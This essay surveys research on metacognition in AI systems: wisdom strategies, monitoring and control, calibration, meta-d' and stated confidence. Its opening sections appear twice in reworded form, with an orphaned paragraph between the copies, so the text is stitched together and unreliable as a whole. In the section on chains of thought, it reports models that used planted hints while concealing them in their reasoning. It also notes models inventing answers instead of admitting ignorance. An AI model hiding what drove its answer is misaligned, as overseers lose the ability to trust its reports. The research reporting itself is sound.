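# Intellectual humility, perspective-taking and context-adaptability in AI systems

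## What the strategies are and what metacognition means for a machine

Metacognition is monitoring one's own thinking and using what one notices to regulate it. A student uses it when she notices that she hasn't understood a paragraph and rereads it. Psychologists have studied metacognition since the 1970s, mostly in connection with memory and learning. Since about 2023, a growing number of computer scientists have asked whether large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have anything comparable.

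Intellectual humility, perspective-taking and context-adaptability are metacognitive strategies that are particularly useful for problems nobody can solve by calculation. Intellectual humility is awareness of what one does and does not know, and of one's own fallibility. Perspective-taking means seeking out other people's viewpoints and giving their interests due weight. Context-adaptability means identifying what makes a situation like or unlike others, and fitting one's strategy to it. All three come from research on human wisdom. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2026), an opinion article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, argues that current AI systems are short of them. It reports no experiment of its own. It proposes a framework, suggests ways to build such strategies into machines and test for them, and argues that wiser systems would be safer.

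### Problems that resist calculation

For well-behaved decisions there is a standard procedure. One lists the possible actions, lists what could happen after each, attaches a probability and a value to every outcome, and picks the action with the highest expected value:

EV(a) = Σ p(o | a) × v(o)

Here p(o | a) is the probability of outcome o given action a, v(o) is the value of that outcome, and the sum runs over all outcomes. An insurer can price a policy this way. Johnson and colleagues call a problem intractable when analytic techniques like this are not suited to it, and most of the obstacles they list mean that some part of the formula is missing.

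Sometimes the values are missing. In one of their examples, the children of a woman named Willa are quarrelling bitterly about money. The money and the siblings' relationship are incommensurable, meaning that nobody can measure them on one scale. A choice can also be transformative, meaning that its outcome changes what the chooser wants. Someone deciding whether to have a child does not know whether to use the values she has now or the ones she will have afterwards.

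In other cases, calculating with probabilities doesn't work. Under radical uncertainty, nobody can list all the possible outcomes, so there is no complete set to sum over. In a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny initial differences grow into large ones. The process that produced past frequencies may be changing, or the case may lie so far outside earlier experience ("out of distribution") that those frequencies are a poor guide to it. Some problems have well-defined terms but require more computation than is feasible. In chess, for example, the rules determine the value of every position under perfect play, but no computer can search the whole game.

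Igor Grossmann, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo and one of Johnson's co-authors, discussed two everyday decisions in the BBC Science Focus article *The one surprising habit shared by the world's best decision-makers*. He said probability theory is of little help in finding the best decision when choosing a partner or deciding whether to switch jobs.

People mostly handle such problems with heuristics, rules of thumb that use a few pieces of information and ignore the rest. Willa may follow the rule that family relationships come first. Ron, a political consultant in another of the article's examples, may follow the rule of avoiding the worst case. Ignoring information can help because a method that fits every detail of past cases also fits chance details that will not recur, a mistake statisticians call overfitting. Using a cruder rule avoids this mistake. Johnson and colleagues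 claim only that heuristics sometimes beat full analysis, and they point to recent work in which researchers question the general preference for simple models.

In the article, an object-level strategy is any procedure that yields a possible solution to a problem. Heuristics are one kind, and narratives are another. Ron, for example, uses his experience to construct a story of how his candidate could lose, which helps him identify what to guard against. Formal calculation is still useful, as when Daphne, a cardiologist, enters her patients' data into a risk-scoring algorithm and treats the score as one input among several.

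There are many of these strategies, and they conflict. "Look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" are both sensible advice, but neither indicates when to follow it instead of the other. In an earlier paper, *Cultivating wisdom through metacognition* (2025), Grossmann and Johnson argued that shortcuts, habits and imitating admirable people often fail when the problem is ill defined. A person with many rules of thumb also needs a way to manage them.

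### Managing the rules of thumb

Metacognitive strategies are strategies for managing object-level strategies. Johnson and colleagues describe three uses for them. The first is to seek inputs, because even a simple rule needs information. Ron, for example, has to check whether he has the facts his scenarios depend on and fill any gaps. The second is to resolve conflicts, as when Daphne has to choose between trusting her own judgment and trusting a knowledgeable expert. The third is to monitor outcomes by checking whether the chosen strategy's result makes sense. Willa normally tells her children to compromise, but she would question that advice if one of them were taking advantage of the other.

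Six strategies do this work in the article's account. Three are mainly about knowledge:

- intellectual humility, awareness of what one does and does not know;
- scenario flexibility, considering the various ways in which a situation could unfold;
- context adaptability, identifying the features that make a situation comparable with others or distinct from them.

The others have a social side:

- epistemic deference, a willingness to defer to someone else's expertise;
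- perspective seeking, drawing on several people's views;
- viewpoint balancing, recognising interests that conflict and integrating them.

Perspective-taking, as defined at the start, covers both perspective seeking and viewpoint balancing. Perspective seeking mostly supplies inputs, context adaptability mostly settles conflicts, and viewpoint balancing is part of monitoring outcomes. The six strategies do not match the three jobs exactly, though, and in practice a single decision uses several of them.

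The article's fullest illustration is Daphne, a world-class cardiologist with a patient whose symptoms she does not understand. She could still get an answer from her usual strategies, such as calculating a risk score, but she recognises that she does not understand the case and that those strategies may therefore not suit it. This recognition is intellectual humility. She then calls a junior colleague who knows more about the patient's history, which is perspective seeking. Before accepting his suggestion, she considers whether something about this patient limits the relevance of what he knows. This is context adaptability. Finally, she accepts his view in place of her own, which is epistemic deference.

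The consultation goes wrong in a different way depending on which step is missing. If she doesn't recognize the gap, she never calls. If she notices it but carries on anyway, the patient is no better off. If she skips the check on relevance, she defers to whoever spoke last. The rule "trust the expert" would not have been enough either, since she is the more eminent expert of the two.

The story is easier than real life, however, because Johnson and colleagues stipulate that the junior colleague knows more about the patient's history, so deferring seems right. A doctor who consulted and deferred in every case, without using any judgment, would behave just as Daphne does here. Telling the two doctors apart requires other cases as well, including some in which the colleague is wrong. Any test of a machine needs a similar range of cases.

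Johnson and colleagues took their list from psychology, where researchers had for decades proposed models of wisdom that overlapped but did not agree. The Berlin Wisdom Model treats wisdom as expertise in important and difficult matters of life, and combines knowledge of human nature with sensitivity to context, uncertainty and the variety of people's values. The MORE Life Experience Model stresses psychological resources that people build up, such as the ability to manage uncertainty. In Robert Sternberg's Balance Theory, wise people balance their own interests with those of other people and society, over both the short and the long term. Wisdom researchers met in Toronto in July 2019 to resolve the confusion. Grossmann, Weststrate and colleagues then used a survey of the field to help set out a common model with two components in *The Science of Wisdom in a Polarized World* (2020). A follow-up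 paper, *A Common Model is Essential for a Cumulative Science of Wisdom*, names these components perspectival metacognition and moral aspirations.

Perspectival metacognition is the set of metacognitive strategies that coordinate several viewpoints on a situation, including one's own. Much other metacognition deals with tasks that have a right answer. Someone who rechecks a sum, or judges whether she will remember a name tomorrow, can find out later whether her judgment was good. When Willa's children both have a point, there is no right answer to check against, and the aim is to see the whole situation clearly enough to act well in it.

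Johnson and colleagues apply this component to machines in detail but say much less about the moral one. They acknowledge that most models of wisdom treat concern for others as central, and suggest that even a self-interested agent may have reason to care about others when it meets the same partners repeatedly or its reputation is at stake. This reasoning may not apply to a language model, which could conceivably be skilled at weighing viewpoints without having any concern for the people who hold them.

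### Monitoring and control

The distinction that matters most in judging machines comes from the study of memory. It is older than the application to AI of the wisdom models just described, and perhaps older than the models themselves, including the Balance Theory.

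## What the strategies are and what metacognition means for a machine

Metacognition is monitoring one's own thinking and using what one notices to regulate it. A student who realises that she has not understood a paragraph and reads it again is using metacognition. Psychologists have studied the ability since the 1970s, mostly in research on memory and learning. Since about 2023, a growing number of computer scientists have asked whether large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have anything comparable.

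Some metacognitive strategies are particularly useful for problems that nobody can solve by calculation. Intellectual humility is awareness of what one does and does not know, and of one's own fallibility. Perspective-taking means seeking out other people's viewpoints and giving their interests due weight. Context-adaptability means identifying what makes a situation like or unlike others, and fitting one's strategy to it. All three come from research on human wisdom. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2026), an opinion article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, argues that current AI systems are short of these strategies. It offers a framework, suggests ways to build such strategies into machines and test for them, and argues that wiser systems would be safer. It reports no experiment of its own.

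### Problems that resist calculation

For well-behaved decisions there is a standard procedure. One lists the possible actions, lists what could happen after each, attaches a probability and a value to every outcome, and picks the action with the highest expected value:

EV(a) = Σ p(o | a) × v(o)

Here p(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if one takes action a, v(o) is the value of that outcome, and the sum runs over all outcomes. An insurer can price a policy this way. Johnson and colleagues call a problem intractable when it is not suited to analytic techniques like this one, and most of the obstacles they list make some part of the formula unavailable.

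Sometimes the values needed to compare options are missing. In one of their examples, a mother named Willa has children who are quarrelling bitterly about money. The money and the siblings' relationship are incommensurable, meaning that nobody can measure them on one scale. A choice can also be transformative, meaning that its outcome changes what the chooser wants. Someone deciding whether to have a child does not know whether to use her current values or the ones she will have afterwards.

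In other cases, calculating with probabilities is unreliable or impossible. Under radical uncertainty, nobody can list all the outcomes, so there is no complete set to sum over. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, tiny initial differences grow into large ones. The process behind the past frequencies may be changing, or the case may lie so far outside earlier experience ("out of distribution") that those frequencies are a poor guide to it. Other problems are fully defined but would take too much computation to solve. The rules of chess, for example, determine the value of every position under perfect play, but no computer can search the whole game.

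BBC Science Focus' *The one surprising habit shared by the world's best decision-makers* gives two everyday examples, choosing a partner and deciding whether to switch jobs. Igor Grossmann, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo and one of Johnson's co-authors, told the magazine that little of game theory or probability theory applies to them.

People mostly handle such problems with heuristics, rules of thumb that use a few pieces of information and ignore the rest. Willa may follow the rule of putting family relationships first, and Ron, a political consultant in another of the article's examples, may follow the rule of avoiding the worst case. Ignoring information can help because a method that fits every detail of past cases also fits chance details that will not recur, a problem statisticians call overfitting. A simpler rule avoids this. Johnson and colleagues claim only that heuristics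 sometimes beat full analysis, and they point to recent work that questions the general preference for simple models.

Heuristics are one kind of object-level strategy, the article's term for any procedure that yields a possible solution to a problem. Narratives are another. Ron uses his experience to construct a story of how his candidate could lose, then uses the story to identify what to guard against. Formal calculation also has a place. Daphne, a cardiologist, uses risk-scoring algorithms and treats the score as one input among several.

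There are many of these strategies, and they conflict. "Look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" are both sensible advice, but neither includes guidance on when to follow it rather than the other. In an earlier paper, *Cultivating wisdom through metacognition* (2025), Grossmann and Johnson argued that shortcuts, habits and imitating admirable people often fail when the problem is ill defined. A person with many rules of thumb also needs a way to manage them.

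### Managing the rules of thumb

A metacognitive strategy is a strategy for managing object-level strategies. Johnson and colleagues describe three functions of metacognitive strategies. The first is seeking inputs, because even a simple rule needs information. Ron, for example, has to check whether he has the facts his scenarios depend on and find any that are missing. The second is resolving conflicts, as when Daphne has to choose between trusting her own judgment and trusting a knowledgeable expert. The third is monitoring outcomes, which means checking whether the chosen strategy's result makes sense. Willa normally tells her children to compromise, but she would question that advice if one of them were taking advantage of the other.

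Six strategies do this work in the article's account. Three are mainly about knowledge:

- intellectual humility, awareness of what one does and does not know;
- scenario flexibility, considering the various ways in which a situation could unfold;
- context adaptability, identifying the features that make a situation comparable with others or distinct from them.

The others have a social side:

- epistemic deference, a willingness to defer to someone else's expertise;
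- perspective seeking, drawing on several people's views;
- viewpoint balancing, recognising interests that conflict and integrating them.

Perspective-taking covers both perspective seeking and viewpoint balancing. Perspective seeking mostly supplies inputs, context adaptability mostly settles conflicts, and viewpoint balancing is one part of monitoring outcomes. The six strategies do not match the three jobs one to one, however, and in practice several operate in a single decision.

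The article's fullest illustration is Daphne, a world-class cardiologist with a patient whose symptoms she does not understand. Her usual strategies, such as calculating a risk score, would still produce an answer. But she recognises that she does not understand the case and that these strategies may therefore not suit it. This recognition is intellectual humility. She then calls a junior colleague who knows more about the patient's history, which is perspective seeking and gives her a way of looking at the case that she did not have. Before adopting his suggestion, she considers whether something about this patient limits the relevance of what he knows. This is context adaptability. She then accepts his view in place of her own, which is epistemic deference.

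The consultation goes wrong in a different way if any one of these steps is missing. If she doesn't notice the gap, she never calls. If she notices it but carries on regardless, the patient is no better off. If she skips the check on relevance, she defers to whoever spoke last. The rule "trust the expert" would not have been enough either, since she is the more eminent of the two.

The story is easier than real life, however, because Johnson and colleagues stipulate that the junior colleague knows more about the patient's history, which makes deferring look like the right choice. A doctor who consulted and deferred in every case, without using any judgment, would behave just as Daphne does here. Telling the two doctors apart requires other cases, including some in which the colleague is wrong, and any test of a machine needs the same range of cases.

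Johnson and colleagues took their list from psychology, where researchers had for decades proposed overlapping but conflicting models of wisdom. The Berlin Wisdom Model defines wisdom as expertise in important and difficult matters of life, combining knowledge of human nature with sensitivity to context, uncertainty and the variety of people's values. The MORE Life Experience Model emphasizes psychological resources that people build up, such as the ability to manage uncertainty. In Robert Sternberg's Balance Theory, wise people balance their own interests with those of other people and society, over the short and long term. In July 2019, wisdom researchers met in Toronto to resolve the disagreements. Grossmann, Weststrate and colleagues (2020) set out a common model in *The Science of Wisdom in a Polarized World*, drawing on a survey of the field. The model has two components, which a follow-up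 paper, *A Common Model is Essential for a Cumulative Science of Wisdom*, calls perspectival metacognition and moral aspirations.

Perspectival metacognition is the set of metacognitive strategies that coordinate several viewpoints on a situation, including one's own. Much other metacognition concerns tasks that have a right answer. Someone who rechecks a sum, or judges whether she will remember a name tomorrow, can find out later whether her judgment was good. When Willa's children both have a point, there is no right answer to check against, and the aim is to see the whole situation clearly enough to act well in it.

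Johnson and colleagues describe in detail how this component would apply to machines, but say much less about the moral one. They acknowledge that most models of wisdom treat concern for others as central, and suggest that even a self-interested agent may have reason to care about others when it deals with the same partners repeatedly or its reputation is at stake. This reasoning does not obviously apply to a language model, which could conceivably be skilled at weighing viewpoints without having any concern for the people who hold them.

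### Monitoring and control

The most useful distinction for judging machines comes from the study of human memory. *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) divides cognitive processes into an object level, which does the task, and a meta-level, which contains a model of the object level. Through monitoring, the meta-level receives information about how the task is going, and through control, it starts, continues or stops an action at the object level.

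Monitoring and control can each occur without the other. Nelson and Narens describe a "spylike" mechanism that has information about a system but no influence over it. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), a set of tests for language models, adds the reverse case of control without monitoring. A system of that kind applies the same policy whether its answers are right or wrong, for example by withholding all of them.

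Even with both in place, the result can be poor. In an experiment by Nelson and R. Jacob Leonesio, college students had to study each item until they were sure they would recall it on a test, and they got 49% right. They seem to have acted on their judgments well enough, but those judgments were inaccurate. Nelson and Narens suspect that people test themselves on material that is still in short-term memory and mistake this for having learned it. Preliminary results indicated that judgments are more accurate when made after a short delay. Nelson and Narens also want more research on the students' motivation, so the explanation was not settled. Later researchers applied the same scheme to reasoning. *Progressing the Development of a Collaborative Metareasoning Framework* describes a framework in which a person's confidence rises and falls as she works on a problem, and its level can trigger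 a decision to carry on or change course.

### What a language model has to manage

A language model is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values. It takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. To produce an answer, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The context window is the text that the network can take in at one time. Developers first adjust the network's values until it predicts a vast body of existing writing well, then train it further to follow instructions.

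Johnson and colleagues see a possible obstacle in this procedure. While the network computes a token, no information flows back from its later layers to its earlier ones, and it predicts one token ahead without any explicit plan. They concede that some planning happens anyway, and the evidence for it is fairly direct. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in 2024. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, internal features for candidate rhyme words became active before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the planned word or injected a different one, the second line changed. So generating text one token at a time does not rule out planning, at least over a distance as short as one line of verse.

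A chain of thought is the intermediate text a model writes before its answer. Each new token depends on everything in the context window, so the working already written affects what comes next, much as figures on scrap paper help a person with long division. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Developers do this largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a scoring procedure rewards the good attempts, and training adjusts the network to make such attempts more likely. The resulting chains often contain remarks such as "wait, let me check that", which may reflect real monitoring or may just be phrases that happened to occur in high-scoring attempts. In either case, the chain is an imperfect record of how the model reached its answer. van Duijn and colleagues report a 2025 experiment in which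 researchers planted hints about the answer in the prompt, and the models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their chains.

Many systems now also act. An agent, in this field, is a language model inside a piece of code (van Duijn and colleagues call it the harness) that calls the model repeatedly, runs its searches and programs, and feeds the results back. Suppose a user asks such a system whether her father can take ibuprofen with his heart medicine. Its object-level options are roughly these:

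- answer from memory, that is, from what training has left in the network;
- calculate, for instance by running a short program to work out a dose;
- search for current guidance on the drugs;
- ask the user which medicine her father takes;
- defer to a pharmacist or a doctor who can see his records.

To manage these options, the system would have to do the same three jobs as Daphne. It would need to recognize that "heart medicine" could mean any of several drugs, that the answer depends on which one, and find out which it is. If its memory suggests that ibuprofen is generally safe but the search turns up a warning, it would need a basis for choosing between them in this patient's case. And it would need to check the finished answer for errors such as a dose ten times too high. Asking and deferring are a little different from the other options because they are often the result of good monitoring.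 But a system that answered every medical question with "ask your doctor" could be following a blanket policy, so its deferring would not be evidence of monitoring.

### A disputed word

Researchers disagree about how much of this counts as metacognition, and the same model could qualify under a loose definition but not a strict one. In the survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) find no clear definition in the machine-learning literature. Many papers use the word when a model simply reflects on its output and revises it, which only loosely matches the psychological concept. Some researchers mean a model's ability to evaluate its own competence from its internal representations. Others mean its internal belief that it knows a claim, whether or not the claim is true. A more demanding proposal, called meta-reflection, requires a model to maintain its performance by changing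 strategy when the task's constraints change and it would otherwise do worse, and to show observable signs of having done so.

Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026), in *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*, take the strict side. For them monitoring is metacognitive only when its result is available for later evaluation or control. They describe the process, in a slightly simplified form, as a chain:

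u → z → a → h

Here u is some intermediate material, z is a signal the system extracts by monitoring and evaluating u, a is the action a control policy selects in response to z, and h is the state the system carries into later work. For example, a system might draft five answers to one question (u), find that they disagree (z), search for evidence (a) and, in the stronger cases, keep a note that questions of this type need a search (h). The five drafts alone would not count as metacognition, and an instruction to revise every answer once would not either, because the revision would not depend on any signal.

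Two of the three, Grossmann and Karimi, also co-wrote *Imagining and building wise machines*, which uses a looser standard. It counts chain-of-thought prompting as metacognitive because the model has to interpret its reasoning and use the interpretation to improve it. By Nelson and Narens's standard this is doubtful. Writing out the steps of a long division is part of doing the division, and it becomes metacognitive when someone looks over the steps, spots a suspicious figure and goes back. Liu and colleagues adopt the broad usage so that their survey can cover the whole field, and a developer who only wants better answers has little reason to care what the method is called. But the broad usage makes results hard to compare. Liu and colleagues cite some studies that find reflective behaviour reminiscent of metacognition and others that find models far from giving effective judgments of confidence.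 These findings may conflict partly because the studies measured different things.

Ji and colleagues also answer the worry that the word "metacognition" attributes a human mind to a machine. They use it functionally, to mean that information about a system's own states and outputs regulates what it does next, and they do not require conscious introspection. On their account, this regulation may take place inside the model, in the surrounding software, or across the model and the people who work with it. So in the ibuprofen example, if the harness compares the model's answer with a drug database and blocks a dangerous dose, the system as a whole has monitoring and control, though the bare model may have neither.

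Because "metacognition" covers so much, van Duijn and colleagues ask three questions about each finding: what exactly does the system monitor, how do we know, and does it use the result to change what it does? The same questions apply to any claim that a language model has one of the six strategies. Suppose a model states that it is 60% sure of an answer. It is supposed to be monitoring the chance that the answer is right, but the statement alone does not establish that it is. Nelson and Narens, in their work with people, treat introspective reports as an instrument whose distortions one has to measure before relying on it. For a model, this means comparing stated confidence with actual accuracy over many questions. Finding out whether the model uses the result requires looking at what it does, for example whether it searches more often when it is 60% sure than when it is 95% sure. Van Duijn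 and colleagues judge the evidence for such use thinner than the evidence for monitoring, and *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) takes a similar view of agents: models may have signals related to their own reliability and still not use them to choose their actions.

Johnson and colleagues believe that perspectival metacognition is the "current weak link for wise AI", on the grounds that it has received less research than object-level strategies. The amount of research doesn't show how well models perform. More relevant is their evidence that language models often invent an answer when they should admit ignorance, and have trouble judging their own capabilities and the strength of their evidence. Johnson and colleagues also list some rudimentary successes, such as sorting mathematical problems by the procedure that solves them. But most of the studies cited here date from 2024 and 2025, and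 developers have since replaced the models tested. The failures are also mainly in how models assess themselves, and bear less directly on how models coordinate several people's viewpoints.

The claim that metacognition is the weak link is best treated as a testable hypothesis. If it is true, a model should be able to carry out the right object-level strategy when told to, but fail to use it when the situation calls for it and no one gives the instruction. A model that fails even with the instruction lacks the object-level skill or the knowledge, and better metacognition would not fix that. The answer may also differ between strategies, since a model that is good at noticing gaps in its knowledge may not be good at weighing the two sides of a family quarrel.

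## Whether a model can tell when it is likely to be wrong

Most experiments on monitoring in language models use the model's judgment of how likely an answer is to be right, which researchers can check. These judgments can be good in two ways, calibration and metacognitive sensitivity, and a model can have one without the other. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. If a well-calibrated model gives 80% confidence to a large batch of answers, about 80% of them should be correct. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones.

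Suppose that two models answer the same ten questions and each gets seven right. Model A gives 70% confidence every time. Model B gives 95% on its seven right answers and 55% on its three wrong ones. The usual measure of calibration, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight:

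ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b, N is the number of answers overall, acc(b) is the share of answers in the group that are right, and conf(b) is the group's average confidence. Model A has a single group whose accuracy and average confidence are both 70%, so its error is 0. Model B has two groups, and its error is 0.7 × |1 − 0.95| + 0.3 × |0 − 0.55| = 0.20.

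Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. A user who rechecked every answer below 90% from Model B would catch all three mistakes. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), a common measure of sensitivity, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Model A scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and Model B scores 1. Model B's fault is also easier to fix, because someone who knew its record could read "55%" as "almost certainly wrong". Model A's constant 70% can't be reinterpreted to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

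### Allowing for the difficulty of the task

AUROC has a weakness too, because it depends partly on how good the model is at the task. A person who can barely tell two wines apart has little evidence to use when she rates her confidence, so her ratings will score poorly even if she uses all of it. Psychologists deal with this problem using signal detection theory, which they developed to study how people tell faint signals from noise. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applies the theory to language models.

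One of their tasks was to decide whether a sentence was positive or negative. The theory treats the model's evidence about each sentence as a single number, low if the sentence seems negative and high if it seems positive. The numbers for each type of sentence form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the centres of the two curves is d' ("d-prime"), which measures how well the model tells the two types apart:

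d' = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of positive sentences that the model labels positive, F is the share of negative sentences that it wrongly labels positive, and z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations. If H is 84% and F is 16%, d' is about 1 − (−1) = 2.

An ideal observer would base its confidence on the same evidence as its answer, and would be surest when the number lay far from the dividing line between the two answers. We can use its d' to calculate how well its confidence would separate right answers from wrong ones. Meta-d' reverses this calculation. It is the d' that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. The M-ratio is meta-d' divided by d'. If the model with a d' of 2 has a meta-d' of 1.5, its M-ratio is 0.75, and its confidence ratings reflect only part of the available information. A ratio of 1 is optimal, though it can exceed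 1 if new information arrives between the answer and the rating.

Servajean and Servajean tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three tasks. The models judged whether sentences were positive, whether they were spoken or written, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from them. Each model judged at least 10,000 sentences per task and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The M-ratios ran from about 0.65 to about 0.90, and all were reliably below 1. These models therefore had substantial but imperfect information about which of their answers were right.

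Correcting for difficulty changed how the models compared. AUROC was closely correlated with d' (a rank correlation of 0.9), so it was partly measuring skill at the task. DeepSeek judging positive and negative sentences seemed better at assessing itself than Mistral judging speech and writing when measured by AUROC, but was worse when measured by the M-ratio, which corrects for difficulty.

The same researchers also tested a simple kind of control by warning the models in the prompt that giving one of the two answers carried a high risk. In most cases the models became more reluctant to give that answer, and GPT-5 did so in every task. A model could do this by switching some of its answers at random, but it would then be worse at telling the two types of sentence apart. If the model in the example above switched half of its "negative" answers to "positive", H would rise to 92% and F to 58%,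 and d' would drop from 2 to about 1.2. In the experiment d' changed clearly in only four of 27 comparisons, which suggests that the models mostly gave up the answers they had least evidence for. Three of those four comparisons involved GPT-5, however, so the evidence is weaker for the model that responded most consistently. A model can also move its threshold in this way without making a separate judgment of confidence.

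In *Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition* (2025), Wang, Wu and colleagues applied a similar measure to an earlier generation of models, including GPT-4. They calculated how much ability a model with ideal self-assessment would need to predict its own failures as well as the tested model did, and compared this with the tested model's actual ability. Their measure was far more stable than ECE or AUROC across eight datasets. They found that stronger models also assessed themselves better, and that the results depended on how they obtained the models' confidence figures.

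### Token probabilities and stated numbers

Researchers can ask a model how confident it is (stated confidence) or compute a figure from the probabilities the network assigned to the tokens of its answer (token confidence). For example, if a model answers "Canberra" and had assigned that word a probability of 0.95, its token confidence is high. Token confidence is a by-product of writing the answer, so the model may not use it even when it predicts errors well.

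In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) analysed the token confidence of four small open models from 2024 over 224,000 answers to factual questions. An earlier version reported M-ratios, which Cacioli has since withdrawn. Calculating an M-ratio requires a choice between two alternatives, so that researchers can calculate d' without using confidence. An open-ended question such as "What is the capital of Australia?" offers no such choice. If researchers also calculate d' from confidence, both halves of the ratio come from the same data, and the result is close to 1 for any model.

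The corrected version uses a measure from information theory instead:

meta-I = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

H(correct) is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before anyone looks at the confidence, and I(correct; confidence) is the amount by which looking at it reduces that uncertainty. In the example of the ten questions, Model A would score 0 and Model B would score 1. The four real models were nearer to Model A, as the results on two sets of quiz-style questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, show:

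| Model | Accuracy on TriviaQA | meta-I on TriviaQA | meta-I on Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 47.8% | 0.300 | 0.145 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 56.0% | 0.206 | 0.085 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.4% | 0.263 | 0.157 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 62.7% | 0.151 | 0.108 |

Even modestly informative confidence scores are useful in practice. When Cacioli kept only the half of Llama-3-8B-Base's answers with the highest token confidence, accuracy rose from 47.8% to 74.0%. For Gemma-2, whose confidence was the least informative on TriviaQA, accuracy rose from 62.7% to 80.1%.

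The ranking of the models is uncertain. The program that marked the answers in earlier versions missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's, because it did not recognise them inside longer sentences. When Cacioli corrected this, Mistral fell from first place to third on TriviaQA, and the evidence for an earlier result, that less accurate models had more informative confidence, largely disappeared. Some marking errors remain. Cacioli also describes Gemma-2 as the least informative model on both sets of questions, although Mistral's figure is lower on Natural Questions.

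Differences between subjects remained after the correction. Confidence was least informative in science and technology for all four models. Gemma-2 scored 0.079 there and 0.275 on popular culture, so a user who had learned to trust its confidence on films would be misled on physics. Whether much larger models have the same weakness is unknown.

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested the stated confidence of six main models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on questions about general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Asked to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up at least 78% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, and it was right on 85% of those questions.

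Some of this looks like a habit of writing round numbers. On a scale from 3 to 38, only seven of the 36 whole numbers are multiples of five, yet these made up 58% of GPT-5.2's responses. Qwen3-30B, a much smaller model, went clearly outside that scale 21% of the time. The choice of scale also affected how useful the numbers were. On the usual scale, M-ratios ranged from 0.62 for Qwen3-30B to 0.92 for GPT-5.2. Every model did better on a scale from 0 to 20, where GPT-5.2 reached 0.95. When the scale started at 60 instead, GPT-5.2's M-ratio fell to 0.69, because the models did not spread their answers over the new range.

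The M-ratios should be treated with caution because Dai and Wang calculate d' from the confidence figures, so Cacioli's objection seems to apply. But the advantage of the 0–20 scale does not depend on the ratio. Meta-d' alone, which here measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, also rose for every model.

It is unclear whether models have better information about their own accuracy than they state. Liu and colleagues offer evidence that they do, but it may rest partly on the withdrawn method. They compare M-ratios of roughly 0.85 to 1.05 for token confidence with 0.62 to 0.92 for stated confidence. They credit the higher range to Wang's group, yet the small open models and short factual questions they describe match Cacioli's study, and the withdrawn method produces ratios near 1. Other comparisons disagree with one another. *Same Answer, Different Confidence*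 (2026) reports that the source that looks better can change with how researchers measure it, even for the same answers. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy* (2026), stated confidence was almost unrelated to accuracy before training (a correlation of 0.04), a much worse result than Dai and Wang's.

### Training, experience and long reasoning

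Developers' choices in training can improve or damage a model's ability to tell when it is likely to be wrong. According to Van Duijn and colleagues, Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that language models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, meaning that their confidence closely matched how often they were right. GPT-4, released in 2023, became less well calibrated when OpenAI trained it further with human feedback. One possible reason is that the reward models used in such training, which score answers in place of human judges, tend to give confident answers higher scores.

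Cacioli's results include one such comparison, between Llama-3-8B before and after instruction training. The instruction-trained version's confidence was less informative on TriviaQA and slightly more informative on Natural Questions. Its score was lower than the original's in science and technology (0.140 against 0.256) but higher in sport (0.350 against 0.269). These results are mixed, and a single pair of models cannot show that instruction training generally harms self-assessment.

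People also learn about their abilities from experience. Someone who has just struggled through a quiz will usually lower her estimate of her score. Liu and colleagues describe a 2025 study in *Memory and Cognition* in which Cash and colleagues compared people's confidence with that of commercial language models on several tasks. The models were largely overconfident and, unlike the people, had trouble adjusting their confidence afterwards to reflect how they had done. A model can use general knowledge of a task to estimate its difficulty in advance, but a good estimate afterwards has to take account of the attempt itself. In a separate study, Barkan and colleagues found that leading models predicted their success better than chance, but their predictions did not improve as they became familiar with the task. Reasoning models were no better than others at predicting their success.

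In some tasks, such as predicting the results of American football games, models' confidence separated right from wrong answers better than people's did. But experiments of this kind often used fewer than 50 examples, so the advantage could easily be due to chance.

Sha and colleagues, whose study Liu and colleagues also summarise, found that long reasoning improved models' performance but made accurate self-assessment harder. This happened even though a reasoning model writes out its working and can look back over it. In some families of models, the smallest had the highest metacognitive sensitivity. Sensitivity also fell when researchers trained small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, a technique known as distillation. Liu and colleagues report the explanation that having many intermediate steps makes the result harder to evaluate.

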